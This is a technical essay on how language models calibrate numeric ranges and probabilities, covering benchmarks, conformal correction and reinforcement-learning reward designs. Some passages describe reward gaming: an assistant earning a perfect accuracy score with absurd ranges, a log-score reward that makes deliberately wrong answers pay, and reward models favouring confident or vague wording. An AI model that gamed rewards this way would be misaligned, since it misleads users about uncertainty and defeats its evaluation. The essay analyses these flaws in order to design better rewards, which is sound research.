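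Zheng and Zhang set their weights with calibration questions, as Cooke does, but don't use his scores. They average the logarithm of the probability each model gave to the right answer, which is the kind of question-by-question scoring Cooke argues against. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) also relies on checkable questions without using his scores. It asked panels of language models to predict how often an AI agent would succeed on a cybersecurity benchmark, given other agents' results. For the two frontier models it tested, the predictions correlated with the real success rates at 0.91 to 0.98. Neither project tests whether a model's 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time.

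The four bins are a useful addition to coverage because they also show whether the assistant tends to guess too high or too low. Cooke's standards for choosing questions also apply to assistants. Colson and Cooke advise against almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts do no better on them than other people, and experts' results on them don't predict how they do on questions in their field. An assistant may also have memorized such facts. Better calibration questions resemble the ones users will ask and have answers that come out after the assistant has given its ranges.

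The p-value itself is poorly suited to scoring an AI assistant. Human experts have time for perhaps 15 questions, but an assistant can answer thousands, and with enough questions even slight miscalibration produces a tiny p-value. Suppose an assistant's "90%" ranges contain the truth 85% of the time, with equal misses on both sides. Its accuracy score would be just under 0.5 on 100 questions and about 0.00002 on 1,000, although its calibration is the same in both cases. Coverage, with a margin of error that allows for related questions, is easier to interpret.

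Cooke's product would also be a dangerous reward for training. If an assistant answered 20 questions about kitchens that all cost between $1,000 and $900,000, it could get a perfect accuracy score without knowing anything about kitchens.

| Number of kitchens | 5% quantile | 50% quantile | 95% quantile | Bin with the true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $999,998 | $999,999 | $1,000,000 | First |
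| 9 | $1 | $999,999 | $1,000,000 | Second |
| 9 | $1 | $2 | $1,000,000 | Third |
| 1 | $1 | $2 | $3 | Fourth |

The bins contain exactly 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true costs, so the accuracy score is 1. With an even background, the information score is above 5.5, because every answer puts at least 45% of the probability within a single dollar. The highest information score among the 322 experts in the older studies that Hanea and Nane examined was 3.81. This is a more elaborate version of the trick with nine unlimited ranges and one absurd one, and asking more questions doesn't prevent it. An analyst would reject such answers at once, but an automatic reward would still count them. The interval score would penalize them heavily, since 18 of the 20 ranges are almost a million dollars wide and the other two miss by at least $997, with a penalty of $20 for each dollar missed.

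## How good are language models' ranges, and can they be corrected afterwards?

QuantSightBench tests whether language models' 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time. Qin and Andriushchenko generated its 1,000 forecasting questions from news articles, including one about how far the world's silver supply will fall short of demand in 2025. The answers came out between September 2025 and January 2026, after all 11 models' training data ended. Before answering, the models could search about 320,000 news articles from earlier in 2025.

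No model reached 90%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by xAI's Grok 4 (76.4%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (75.3%). DeepSeek v3.2 came last with 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, chance shifts these figures by only two or three points, so it might explain some of the ranking but not why every model fell short of 90%.

Some of the questions also left little to forecast. One was how many deaths officials had confirmed by October 2025 from that June's Air India crash. Across all models, coverage was about 86% on questions that took one round of searching and 65% on those that took five. Qin and Andriushchenko think coverage was lower because the questions that took more rounds were harder, not because the extra searching made the answers worse.

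On the log-scaled interval score, where lower is better, GPT-5.4 got 7.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 7.0. Both are poor scores. If beliefs follow a normal curve on the log scale, an honest forecaster would average 7.3 only if the top of each 90% range were about 340 times the bottom. A few gross errors may account for much of the poor performance. Answering in thousands when the question asks for single units adds about 20 × ln 1,000, or 138 points, to a model's score on that question, so one such error per hundred questions raises the average by 1.4.

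Models with similar coverage can also score differently. GPT-5.1's ranges covered slightly fewer outcomes than GPT-5.4's (74.6%) but scored better because they were closer to the outcomes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave wide ranges that still missed 32% of the time.

Coverage fell as the numbers got larger. Most models' ranges contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of answers above 100,000, and several contained less than half of the latter. Part of the drop comes from grouping questions by their true answers, which puts more of the unexpectedly high outcomes in the top group, so even a calibrated forecaster would do somewhat worse there. Grouping questions by forecast size would avoid this.

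All the models gave wider ranges, relative to the true value, on questions where their midpoints were further off. This suggests that they adjust to difficulty, as Yaniv and Foster's respondents did. But Qin and Andriushchenko divide both the width and the error by the true value, so an unexpectedly small true value inflates both, which creates some of the correlation even if the models don't adjust.

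Models also gave wider ranges when the prompt asked for 95% instead of 80%, but not wide enough, and they fell further short at higher levels. When the prompt named no level, GPT-5.4's coverage dropped from 75.3% to 68.2% and Opus 4.6's from 73.6% to 67.0%. Their scores got much worse, rising from 7.3 to 11.4 and from 7.0 to 10.7. A homeowner who asks what a kitchen will cost can therefore get a better range by naming a level.

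### Are larger and newer models better?

In QuantSightBench, newer models generally had higher coverage within the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google families. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage for larger models in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*. They asked 11 models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious, and requested 95% intervals. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the truth 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and no model got above 44%.

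These figures are so low that the wording of the questions may be partly responsible. The sample prompt asks for a percentage and "a 95% confidence interval". For a survey of thousands of people, a statistician's confidence interval is only a few points wide, because it accounts for sampling error but not for the model's uncertainty about the result. A model that read the phrase this way would give very narrow ranges without misjudging its own knowledge.

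Reasoning for longer didn't reliably help. Hobor and colleagues found that more effort widened the intervals but didn't significantly change their coverage. In QuantSightBench, Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort, while GPT-5.1's was highest at medium effort. In a small trial by Hobor and colleagues, searching the web made results worse overall, particularly for models that were already accurate.

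For more recent models, the best evidence comes from data analysis. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave 12 models invented datasets and asked them to estimate causal effects, such as how much irrigation increases soil erosion, with 95% intervals. The models wrote and ran their own code. Their intervals contained the true effect 39% of the time overall, and 46% of the time for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

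In 72% of the misses, the model's estimate was close to the truth but the interval was too narrow. Half of those intervals needed to be at least 2.7 times as wide to reach the true effect. Coverage was 79% when the data had no measurement problems and 29% when those problems were worst. Nearly all the failed analyses used standard methods for computing the interval, which account for chance variation in the sample but can leave out mistakes in reconstructing badly measured variables. A model doesn't use those methods to arrive at a range for next year's silver deficit, so the 39% is weak evidence of how GPT-6 Astra would do on QuantSightBench.

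More capable models can also give worse ranges. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models for five quantiles of quantities that grow fast and may suddenly stop growing. One test used weekly measles cases in American states from 1928 to 1962. Models with higher scores on general benchmarks made better forecasts two weeks ahead (rank correlation 0.64) but worse ones twenty weeks ahead (−0.41), by which time most outbreaks had peaked. A similar reversal appeared in simulated epidemics, but not in series that grew in a straight line before crashing.

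The problem was in the upper quantiles. The more capable models detected the growth and raised their 90% quantile accordingly, but their 10% quantile hardly moved, so their ranges widened. The CRPS penalizes this extra width, but counting how often the true value falls inside the range wouldn't reveal it.

The problem was not simply a lack of knowledge. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, its answer included the possibility that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation, but its medians still followed the trend and were about seven million times too high.

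### Worth about five data points

Coverage doesn't measure how much a model knows. In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) compared models' estimates with those someone could make from a few random records. They took 178 statistics from databases of job advertisements, start-up companies and Americans' health. Most described randomly chosen subgroups, such as adults with diabetes who take medication for depression, so the answers were unlikely to appear in training data. Each model gave a full probability distribution for each statistic.

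OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the truth than an estimate from five records in 37% of the job questions, 51% of the start-up questions and 74% of the health questions. Against an estimate from 30 records, the figures were 9%, 51% and 38%. By this standard, a homeowner who knew what five randomly chosen kitchens like hers had cost could estimate the average about as well as the model. Combining the model's estimate with the records still usually gave a better answer than the records alone.

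The distributions were too narrow for start-ups but too wide for jobs. On the CRPS, o4-mini did about as well as the five records for start-ups, slightly worse for health, and 2.4 times as badly for jobs. Changing the system prompt, the amount of reasoning, or how the model was asked for its distribution made little difference.

### When someone else fixes the width

An evaluator can also choose the range and ask for the probability. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, did this with a test called LifeEval. They gave 11 models a person's sex and current age, and asked them to guess the age of death and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the right probability for any guess.

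For a margin of one year, the models' average stated probability was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The models were therefore overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones, as people are. Michael and colleagues attribute this pattern to stated confidence changing too little with difficulty.

The five models trained to reason before answering were much better calibrated than the six ordinary chat models. The reasoning models had an average confidence of 53.5% and an average true probability of 54.2%, while the chat models had an average confidence of 66.5% and an average true probability of 52.8%. The reasoning models' confidence also followed the true probability much more closely, with an average correlation of 0.94 compared with 0.48.

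With the width fixed, a model can't narrow the range to be more informative, which may be one reason the reasoning models did so well. Life tables are also common knowledge, and the models may have been trained on them, so LifeEval is easier in that respect than a question about silver.

### The tunnel hypothesis

A model whose ranges are too narrow may be reporting less uncertainty than its own calculations imply. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a specific version of this idea to explain results on its benchmark, FermiEval. The benchmark consists of rough estimation problems from a school science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is a power of ten (10¹³ for the pennies), and the model gives the lowest and highest plausible powers.

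The main tests used three small, cheap models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, called Grok-3-mini in the text and Grok 4 Fast in the results table. Their 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time on average. Asking for a higher confidence level made almost no difference. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

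Epstein and colleagues suggest that the model has a reasonable distribution F for the answer but each time uses only a randomly positioned slice of it, which holds a share β of the total probability. The model reports the slice's 5% and 95% quantiles as if they were those of F. Its 90% interval therefore holds 90% of the slice, which is only 0.9β of F's probability.

With β = 0.65, coverage should be 58.5% at the 90% level, 62% at 95% and 64% at 99%. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was close to these figures, given a margin of error of about four points with 500 test questions. But Dorst and Mandelkern's theory of guessing also predicts that coverage stays flat as the confidence level rises, and a model trained on human writing might guess as people do.

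Asking for the two bounds in separate conversations would help distinguish these explanations. Separate questions raised people's coverage, but they shouldn't raise a model's if the tunnel hypothesis is right, because each answer would still come from a random slice. With β = 0.65, the expected coverage would stay at 58.5%.

Another test is to ask how likely the range is to be right. People seem to know that their ranges are too narrow, but a model working from a slice would answer "90%" if asked in the same conversation. If asked in a new conversation, it would be working from a different slice, and its answers would average about 77%, still well above the 58.5% of ranges that are actually right.

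The simplest check would be to repeat the question. With β = 0.65, the lower bound should fall anywhere from the 3% to the 38% quantile of F, and the upper bound should move with it. A model that gives nearly the same narrow range every time isn't choosing random slices. Epstein and colleagues report none of these experiments.

Some existing results count against the simplest form of the hypothesis, in which each query uses only a slice of the distribution. Before GPT-4o-mini writes anything, it assigns a probability to each possible first token (a word, part of a word, or number). Intervals built from these probabilities covered 85% to 90% of the answers, far more than the intervals the model wrote out. If the hypothesis were right, the intervals built from token probabilities should have been too narrow as well.

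Epstein and colleagues also describe a version in which the narrowing happens as the model reasons, because each step commits it to one line of thought. That fits the token result, since the first token comes before any reasoning, but it fits less well with Hobor and colleagues' findings that more reasoning made intervals wider and that models with no reasoning stage were about as overconfident as the rest.

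The LifeEval results count against both explanations. A model that ignored the tails would overstate its chance of being right to within 20 years, but the models understated it. And a tendency to favor informative ranges can't explain the models' overconfidence about being right to within one year, because the evaluator had already fixed the width of the range.

### Widening ranges by past errors

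Conformal prediction can correct ranges that are too narrow even when the cause is unknown. It uses a forecaster's errors on past questions to decide how far to widen the next range. Epstein and colleagues use split conformal prediction, which sets aside some questions with known answers to measure those errors.

Suppose an assistant has given 80% ranges for nine kitchens whose final costs are now known. The figures below are invented and in thousands of dollars. Each kitchen's score is the distance from its final cost to the nearer bound of its range, positive if the cost fell outside the range and negative if it fell inside.

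| Kitchen | Range | Actual cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–30 | 24 | −4 |
| 2 | 15–25 | 27 | 2 |
| 3 | 40–60 | 52 | −8 |
| 4 | 30–45 | 51 | 6 |
| 5 | 60–80 | 65 | −5 |
| 6 | 18–26 | 15 | 3 |
| 7 | 25–35 | 34 | −1 |
| 8 | 70–95 | 112 | 17 |
| 9 | 22–32 | 41 | 9 |

Only four of the nine ranges contain the cost. To correct the next one:

1. Sort the scores: −8, −5, −4, −1, 2, 3, 6, 9, 17.
2. Multiply the desired coverage by the number of past cases plus one, and round up. Here 0.8 × 10 = 8.
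3. Take the eighth score, which is 9.
4. Move both bounds of the new range outwards by that amount.

If the assistant's next answer is "$22,000 to $28,000", the corrected range is $13,000 to $37,000. This works because the tenth kitchen's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, as long as it is the same kind of kitchen as the first nine. Its score therefore has at least an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth-lowest of the nine known scores, in which case the corrected range contains the cost. The argument doesn't depend on how the assistant produced its ranges or on the shape of the cost distribution.

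For 90% coverage, the rule uses the ninth score, which gives a corrected range of $5,000 to $45,000. For 95% coverage, it requires a tenth score, which doesn't exist. A guaranteed 95% range requires at least 19 past cases, and a guaranteed 99% range at least 99.

In FermiEval, the correction brought all three models close to the requested coverage. Their average interval score fell by 25% at the 90% level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%. The large gain at 99% mostly reflects how bad the original intervals were. GPT-4o-mini's score at that level fell from 238 to 109, measured in powers of ten, which is still terrible. With 500 past questions, the size of the correction at 99% depends on the fifth-largest miss, so a few wild answers determine how wide the other ranges have to be, as with Yaniv and Foster's factor of 17.

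Adding a fixed number of dollars to every range makes little sense if some jobs cost $5,000 and others $150,000. FermiEval avoids this by working in powers of ten, so moving a bound by one unit multiplies or divides it by ten. Hobor and colleagues instead divide each past error by the width of the range the model gave, so wider ranges get larger corrections. This method brought coverage close to 95% in most cases.

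Their multiplier was typically between 2 and 5, which they describe as making the intervals two to five times as wide. The corrected intervals were actually 4 to 10 times as wide, because the method extends the interval by that multiple of its full original width on each side of the estimate. They also recommend at least 15 past cases for each model and subject, fewer than the 19 that a guaranteed 95% range requires.

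This kind of correction relies on the model giving wider ranges where its errors are larger. Otherwise, the corrected ranges will be too wide on easy questions and too narrow on hard ones, even if overall coverage is right. Renda and colleagues found that uncertainty tracked accuracy fairly well for the health statistics, but not necessarily for jobs or start-ups.

Moving both bounds outward by the same amount also makes the range wider than necessary if the errors are mostly in one direction. For example, Hobor and colleagues found that models greatly underestimated American health statistics, with a median estimate of 18% when the true median was 40%. Correcting the two bounds separately would move the upper one further than the lower one.

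### Token probabilities and repeated questions

A model's token probabilities can also give a range, and this method needs fewer past answers, or none. In FermiEval each answer is a whole-number exponent of ten, so the probabilities of the first token can serve as a distribution over answers. Suppose a model estimates the cost of a kitchen this way, with probabilities of 50% for an exponent of 4, 30% for 5, 12% for 3, 5% for 6 and 3% for 7. The three largest probabilities add up to 92%, so the 90% interval covers exponents 3 to 5, or $1,000 to $100,000.

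For GPT-4o-mini, this raised coverage from 63% to 85% at the 90% level and from 64% to 90% at the 99% level. The interval score improved at 95% and 99% but worsened at 90%, rising from 27.9 to 33.3, because the wider ranges added more to the score than the reduction in misses removed. The conformal correction scored better at all three levels.

Epstein and colleagues could use this method with only one of their three main models, because the other companies' interfaces didn't provide enough token probabilities. The method is also better suited to answers that fit in a single token, since the first token of "$47,500" may be just "47", which could also begin $47 or $47 million.

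Any model can be asked the same question many times. Epstein and colleagues prove that pooling the answers recovers the right range if the tunnel hypothesis is true. A user who wants a 90% range asks for one repeatedly, then takes the 5% quantile of all the lower bounds and the 95% quantile of all the upper bounds. With 100 answers, those are roughly the fifth-lowest lower bound and the fifth-highest upper bound.

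With β = 0.65, the lower bounds are spread evenly between the 3.25% and 38.25% quantiles of F. One twentieth of the way between them is 3.25% + 0.05 × 35% = 5%, the quantile the user wanted. The same happens for every β, so we don't need to know how narrow the slices are. Averaging the bounds instead would give the 21% and 79% quantiles, a range that covers no more than a single answer does.

The proof assumes that the answers vary as the hypothesis describes, and Epstein and colleagues didn't try the method on a language model. If every answer shares the same mistake, asking again only repeats it. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) tested language models' estimates of the coefficients in statistical models and found that rewording the question made the errors no more independent than repeating it word for word. So a hundred answers may contain little more information than a few,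 and the pooled range can still be too narrow.

### What the conformal guarantee leaves out

Of these methods, only conformal prediction has a guarantee that doesn't depend on a theory of how models work. But the guarantee holds only on average, which matters most when there are few past cases. With only nine past kitchens, the errors may happen to be small, making the correction too small. There is about a 7% chance that future "80%" ranges corrected this way will contain the truth less than 60% of the time. Having hundreds of past cases nearly removes this risk.

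More data doesn't ensure the right coverage for each kind of question, because the guarantee applies only to the average across all of them. Too many misses on complicated kitchen jobs can be offset by too few on simple ones. The assistant can calculate a separate correction for each type of job if it has enough past cases of each, but this gives no assurance for a job unlike any of those types.

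The past cases must also resemble the new ones. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026) lists common reasons they might not, including gradual change over time and data collection that depends on earlier results. If timber prices jump, corrections based on last year's kitchens will be too small. An evaluator can give more weight to the past cases that most resemble the new one, but usually has to estimate the right weights.

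A correction may stop working if the model changes after calibration, even if the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, applied conformal prediction to eight small models answering multiple-choice questions, where the "range" is a set of options. They aimed for 90% coverage and got 90.2% when the models ran with the same settings throughout. When they calibrated under one group of settings and tested under another, changing only how far the model was compressed and its "temperature" (which makes its probabilities flatter or sharper), average coverage on one benchmark fell to 63.9%.

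Calibrating under every setting and always using the largest correction restores the guarantee but makes the sets larger. This only works for settings that someone has tested in advance, so a company that replaces the model behind its assistant has to measure the new model's errors before it can rely on the correction again.

A renovation firm could do all this, because its assistant would estimate similar kitchens every week and the firm would see every final bill. A general assistant may estimate the cost of a kitchen, then the population of medieval Cairo, then the price of a company, and it rarely learns what the kitchen cost. Someone also has to decide which earlier questions count as similar, and the guarantee doesn't cover that choice. Applying a single correction to everything would be a poor substitute, because it would widen the job estimates in OpenEstimate, which were already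 too wide, along with the start-up estimates that needed widening.

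## What reward would train a model to report honest quantiles?

Instead of correcting a model's ranges afterwards, its developer can train it to give better ones in the first place. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which works in a loop:

1. The model receives a prompt, such as a description of a kitchen job.
2. It writes several complete answers, called rollouts, which differ because it picks each word partly at random.
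3. A program or a person gives each rollout a number, the reward.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model slightly so that rollouts with high rewards become more likely.

Over thousands of prompts, the model moves towards the answers with the highest average reward. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each rollout with the others for the same question by subtracting the group's average reward from the rollout's own reward.

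Suppose the reward is minus the interval score at the 90% level. Four rollouts give ranges, in thousands of dollars, for a kitchen that ended up costing $60,000.

| 90% range | Interval score | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|
| 55–65 | 10 | +203 |
| 40–90 | 50 | +163 |
| 4–150 | 146 | +67 |
| 22–28 | 646 | −433 |

The update makes the first three ranges more likely and the last one less likely. The 55–65 range gets the largest increase, although nothing in the prompt justified such precision. If another kitchen with the same description had cost $35,000, that range would have scored 410. Honest ranges score best only on average, so the training needs many questions.

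### Ratings before the bills arrive

Much of an assistant's training uses opinions instead of outcomes. People rate or compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the assistant learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

When people rate a cost estimate for a kitchen before the work is done, they can't penalize a miss unless they already know roughly what kitchens cost. The model then earns the most reward by giving a very narrow range if raters like narrow ranges, as Yaniv and Foster's respondents did, or a very wide one if they like caution.

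Recent evidence suggests that confidence is the bigger temptation, although the studies looked at wording, not numeric ranges. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people who had first rated the importance of seven qualities in an AI's answers. Factuality averaged 88.7 out of 100, second only to helpfulness. But among answers to the same prompt, ratings were at least as strongly associated with length, formatting and refusal wording as with text-based measures of the seven qualities.

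Those measures are crude, and people who cared more about a quality did favour models that other people saw as strong on it, so they may have rewarded factuality as they perceived it. That could still reward assertiveness, because Chen and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding by Hosking and colleagues that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are.

Reward models similarly give confident answers higher scores. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. A good reward model should score a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one, but all five scored the confident one higher. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at scoring it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. The researchers reduced the bias by removing the part of the models' internal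 activity that distinguished hedged from direct answers.

Reward models may penalize a wide range such as "$10,000 to $80,000" less heavily than a disclaimer, because the range tells the reader much more. They can also be too lenient. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that they favour vague statements more than people do, which could teach an assistant to reply that "costs vary depending on many factors".

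### Four rewards based on outcomes

A developer can avoid these problems by computing the reward from the true value. This requires questions whose answers the developer knows and the model doesn't, such as what past kitchen projects ended up costing, or forecasting questions that have since been settled. The table compares four reward designs.

| What the reward scores | Best answer | What the developer must choose | Main weakness |
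|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiles stated in one answer | The model's honest quantiles | Levels and scale | A mild penalty for invalid answers makes it worth breaking the format on hard questions |
| The spread of many sampled answers | Samples that vary as much as the truth might | Number of samples | With few samples, slightly too little spread pays |
| Probabilities stated for bins | The model's honest probabilities | The bins | Differences within a bin don't count |
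| Whether an answer is right, plus stated confidence | The answer most likely to count as right, with an honest probability | How close counts as right | The likeliest answer can be a poor estimate |

### Scoring the quantiles a model states

The most direct design is to ask the model for a range and score it with the interval score or the pinball loss. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest using QuantSightBench's log-scaled interval score as a reward, but did not try it. No one appears to have published results yet for a language model trained this way on the ranges it writes.

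The closest evidence comes from training models to predict the probabilities of events. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, each with a different proper score as the reward. They used 7,076 yes-or-no questions about the news, such as whether a candidate would win an election. As in *Future-as-Label* (2026), the model saw only information from before a cutoff date, and later news supplied the answer.

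On 965 new questions, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 11.0 percentage points for the untrained model and between 4.3 and 9.5 points for the trained ones. Outcome-based rewards can therefore improve a model's stated probabilities. But the five trained models differed, even though honest reporting gave the best expected result under every score. Part of the difference may be chance, since the main comparison used one training run per score.

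Scoring stated quantiles also encourages a model to give the same range each time. Suppose a model asked for a 95% quantile answers $100,000 half the time and $200,000 the other half. Whatever the kitchen costs, its average pinball loss is at least as high as if it had always answered $150,000, because the loss is convex in the stated quantile. Training therefore pushes the model to combine its different lines of reasoning into one range. Epstein and colleagues similarly think a model's stated belief should take into account what it would believe if asked again.

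### Scoring the spread of many answers

Another approach keeps each answer as a single number and trains the variation between answers. When developers train models to predict numbers, a common reward is minus the squared error of each rollout. The model then does best by always giving the mean of its belief, since any variation around the mean lowers the expected reward. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026) replaces this with a Distribution-Aware Reward, which treats the rollouts as a forecast distribution and scores that distribution with the CRPS.

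For K rollouts with predictions p₁ to p_K and a true value y, the reward for the whole group is

R = −(1/K) Σₖ |pₖ − y| + (1/2K²) Σₖ Σₗ |pₖ − pₗ|.

The first term penalizes predictions for being far from the truth, and the second rewards them for being far from each other. Each rollout's credit is R minus what R would have been without it.

Park and colleagues give an example in which the truth is 5 and the predictions are 3, 4 and 8. The average distance from the truth is 2, and the spread term is 20/18, or 1.11, so R is −0.89.

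| Prediction | R without it | Credit | Credit minus average | Squared-error reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.00 | 0.11 | −0.17 | +0.67 |
| 4 | −1.25 | 0.36 | +0.08 | +3.67 |
| 8 | −1.25 | 0.36 | +0.08 | −4.33 |

Under squared error, training would strongly discourage 8, the prediction furthest from the truth. Under the new reward, 8 gets as much credit as 4 because 8 is the only prediction above the truth. The prediction 3 adds little to a group that already contains 4, so it gets below-average credit and becomes less likely.

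Park and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with 12 rollouts per question to predict the running time of GPU code, the memory use of Python programs, and three properties of molecules. On all five tasks, it had a lower error than the same model trained with squared error or by ordinary fine-tuning on the right answers. For running times, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the true values, compared with 0.60 for squared error and 0.61 for fine-tuning. Adding a variance bonus to the squared-error reward gave 0.59. Training a separate numeric output with the pinball loss gave 0.58, but this doesn't test scoring quantiles that the model writes out.

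Coverage of 90% ranges was off by 3 percentage points on average, compared with 15 for fine-tuning and 42 for squared error. But Park and colleagues measured this after rescaling every method's spread, so it doesn't show that the samples themselves varied enough.

Their other figures suggest that the samples varied far too little. A calibrated model's samples should have a standard deviation about as large as its typical error. For the three molecular properties, the standard deviations were 0.26, 0.31 and 0.13, while the root-mean-square errors were 0.87, 2.36 and 0.78, three to eight times as large. If errors and samples follow normal curves, 90% ranges taken directly from the samples would contain the true value only 17% to 37% of the time.

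Repetition may be one cause. Training ran for up to 300 steps of 256 questions each, or up to 76,800 questions in total. That is far more than these datasets contain, so the model was trained on the same answers many times. It could become justifiably confident about those molecules without getting any better at predicting new ones.

Even if the spread of answers were perfect, a user who sees only one answer would not learn the spread. One homeowner might be told "$60,000" and another with an identical kitchen "$12,000", and neither would be given a range. Each answer would also be a random draw from the model's belief, which is less accurate on average than the median. For a normally distributed belief, the draw's average error is √2 times the median's.

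An assistant could sample many answers behind the scenes and report their quantiles, if the user accepts the extra computation. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar reduce that computation in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) by training small predictors to estimate the quantiles from the model's internal state, without generating the samples. These estimates describe what the model would have answered, so they are useful only if those answers vary as much as they should.

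### Probabilities for bins

A model can also state a whole distribution in one answer by giving a probability for each of several bins. Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *GPU Forecasters* to save time in the search for faster GPU programs. Their model reads a program's code and predicts its speed relative to a reference program, so that only promising programs need testing on a real GPU. Exact running times are too hard to predict from code, so the model gives probabilities for eight bins of relative speed, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale.

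They trained GPT-OSS-20B with three rewards. One gave a point if the bin the model rated most likely was correct. The other two combined that point with a score for all eight probabilities, either the Brier score, which treats every wrong bin alike, or the CRPS, which penalizes probability less if it is in a bin close to the truth. Adding the point doesn't give the model an incentive to misreport its probabilities, because the bin an honest forecaster rates most likely also has the best chance of earning the point.

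The untrained model's confidence in its chosen bin differed from its accuracy by an average of 44 percentage points. Training with the Brier score reduced this gap by 11 points, leaving it above 30, while each of the other rewards reduced it by about 3. High confidence became a worse guide to which predictions were close when the model was rewarded for correctness alone.

Khan and colleagues expected the CRPS to help more than the Brier score in choosing which programs to test, because the bins are ordered and only the CRPS takes that order into account. They tested only the top-ranked candidates and measured how close the best one came to the fastest program available. Compared with the untrained model, training with the Brier score brought the result about 2 points closer, while training with the CRPS left it 1 point further away. This is weak evidence against the CRPS, because the untrained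 model's results varied by almost 4 points between repeats.

For a kitchen, 20 bins would cover $1,000 to $1 million if the top of each bin were about 1.4 times its bottom. If the cumulative probability passes 95% in the bin from $90,500 to $128,000, the model's 95% quantile could be anywhere in that bin. Someone also has to choose the bins before the model answers, which is easy for one type of question but harder for an assistant that may be asked about anything. The probabilities must also add up to one. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), which trains models to give a probability for each possible answer, assigns a reward of −1 when they don't.

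### Adding confidence to right-or-wrong rewards

Models that reason before answering often train on questions with checkable answers, earning 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess costs nothing under this reward, however confident it sounds. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model to state its confidence q as well, and change the reward to

reward = c − (q − c)²,

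where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They call this reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR.

They prove that the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, and is then

p − p(1 − p) = p².

Since p² rises with p, a better answer always earns more.

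This doesn't work with every proper score. If the logarithmic score replaces the squared term, an answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 when the model honestly reports 50% confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model does better with the wrong answer unless it can find one at least 65% likely to be right. Damani and colleagues therefore require a bounded score.

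The RLCR study trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which had been removed. With the ordinary reward, the model's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 37 percentage points. RLCR reduced this to 3 points, with almost the same accuracy (62.1% compared with 63.0%). In mathematics, the gap fell from 26 points to 10. On six other sets of unfamiliar questions, the gap was 46 points after ordinary training and 21 after RLCR, so the improvement carried over, but the model was still poorly calibrated.

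An estimate of a kitchen's cost can be wrong by a little or a lot. If only the exact figure counts as right, p is close to zero for every answer and the model learns almost nothing. The developer could instead count an answer as right if it is within $5,000 of the bill, but the best answer is then the centre of the $10,000 range most likely to contain the bill. For the lognormal curve fitted to all kitchens, that answer is "about $8,600, with 26% confidence". The median, $24,000, has only a 15% chance of being within $5,000 of the bill. The model would report its confidence honestly, but most kitchens would cost far more than its estimate.

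Measuring closeness as a percentage on a log scale would make the median the best answer again, but the user would still learn the probability of only one range, whose width the developer chose. Letting the model choose the width would be worse, because rewarding hits would again encourage unlimited ranges.

The interval score doesn't need a separate term for correctness, because it already rewards a model for knowing more. Adding one can also cause trouble during training. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a method called DCPO, which trains a model's reasoning and stated confidence separately because improving accuracy can conflict with improving calibration.

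### Reading confidence from the critic

A model can also learn how large its errors tend to be without stating a range. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older training algorithm, uses a second model, called the critic, to predict the reward an answer will get while the main model is writing it. PPO then reinforces answers that do better than predicted. Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Critic to Confidence* that if the reward depends on the size of the error, the critic learns to predict that size. They keep the critic after training and use its prediction as a measure of confidence.

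Two rewards were tried. The first is minus the absolute error, for which the best answer is the median. The second is 8 × exp(−error²/200), which falls from 8 for a perfect answer to almost nothing for an error of 30. Under this second reward, the best answer is the value with the most probability close to it, which can differ from the median when the model's belief is skewed.

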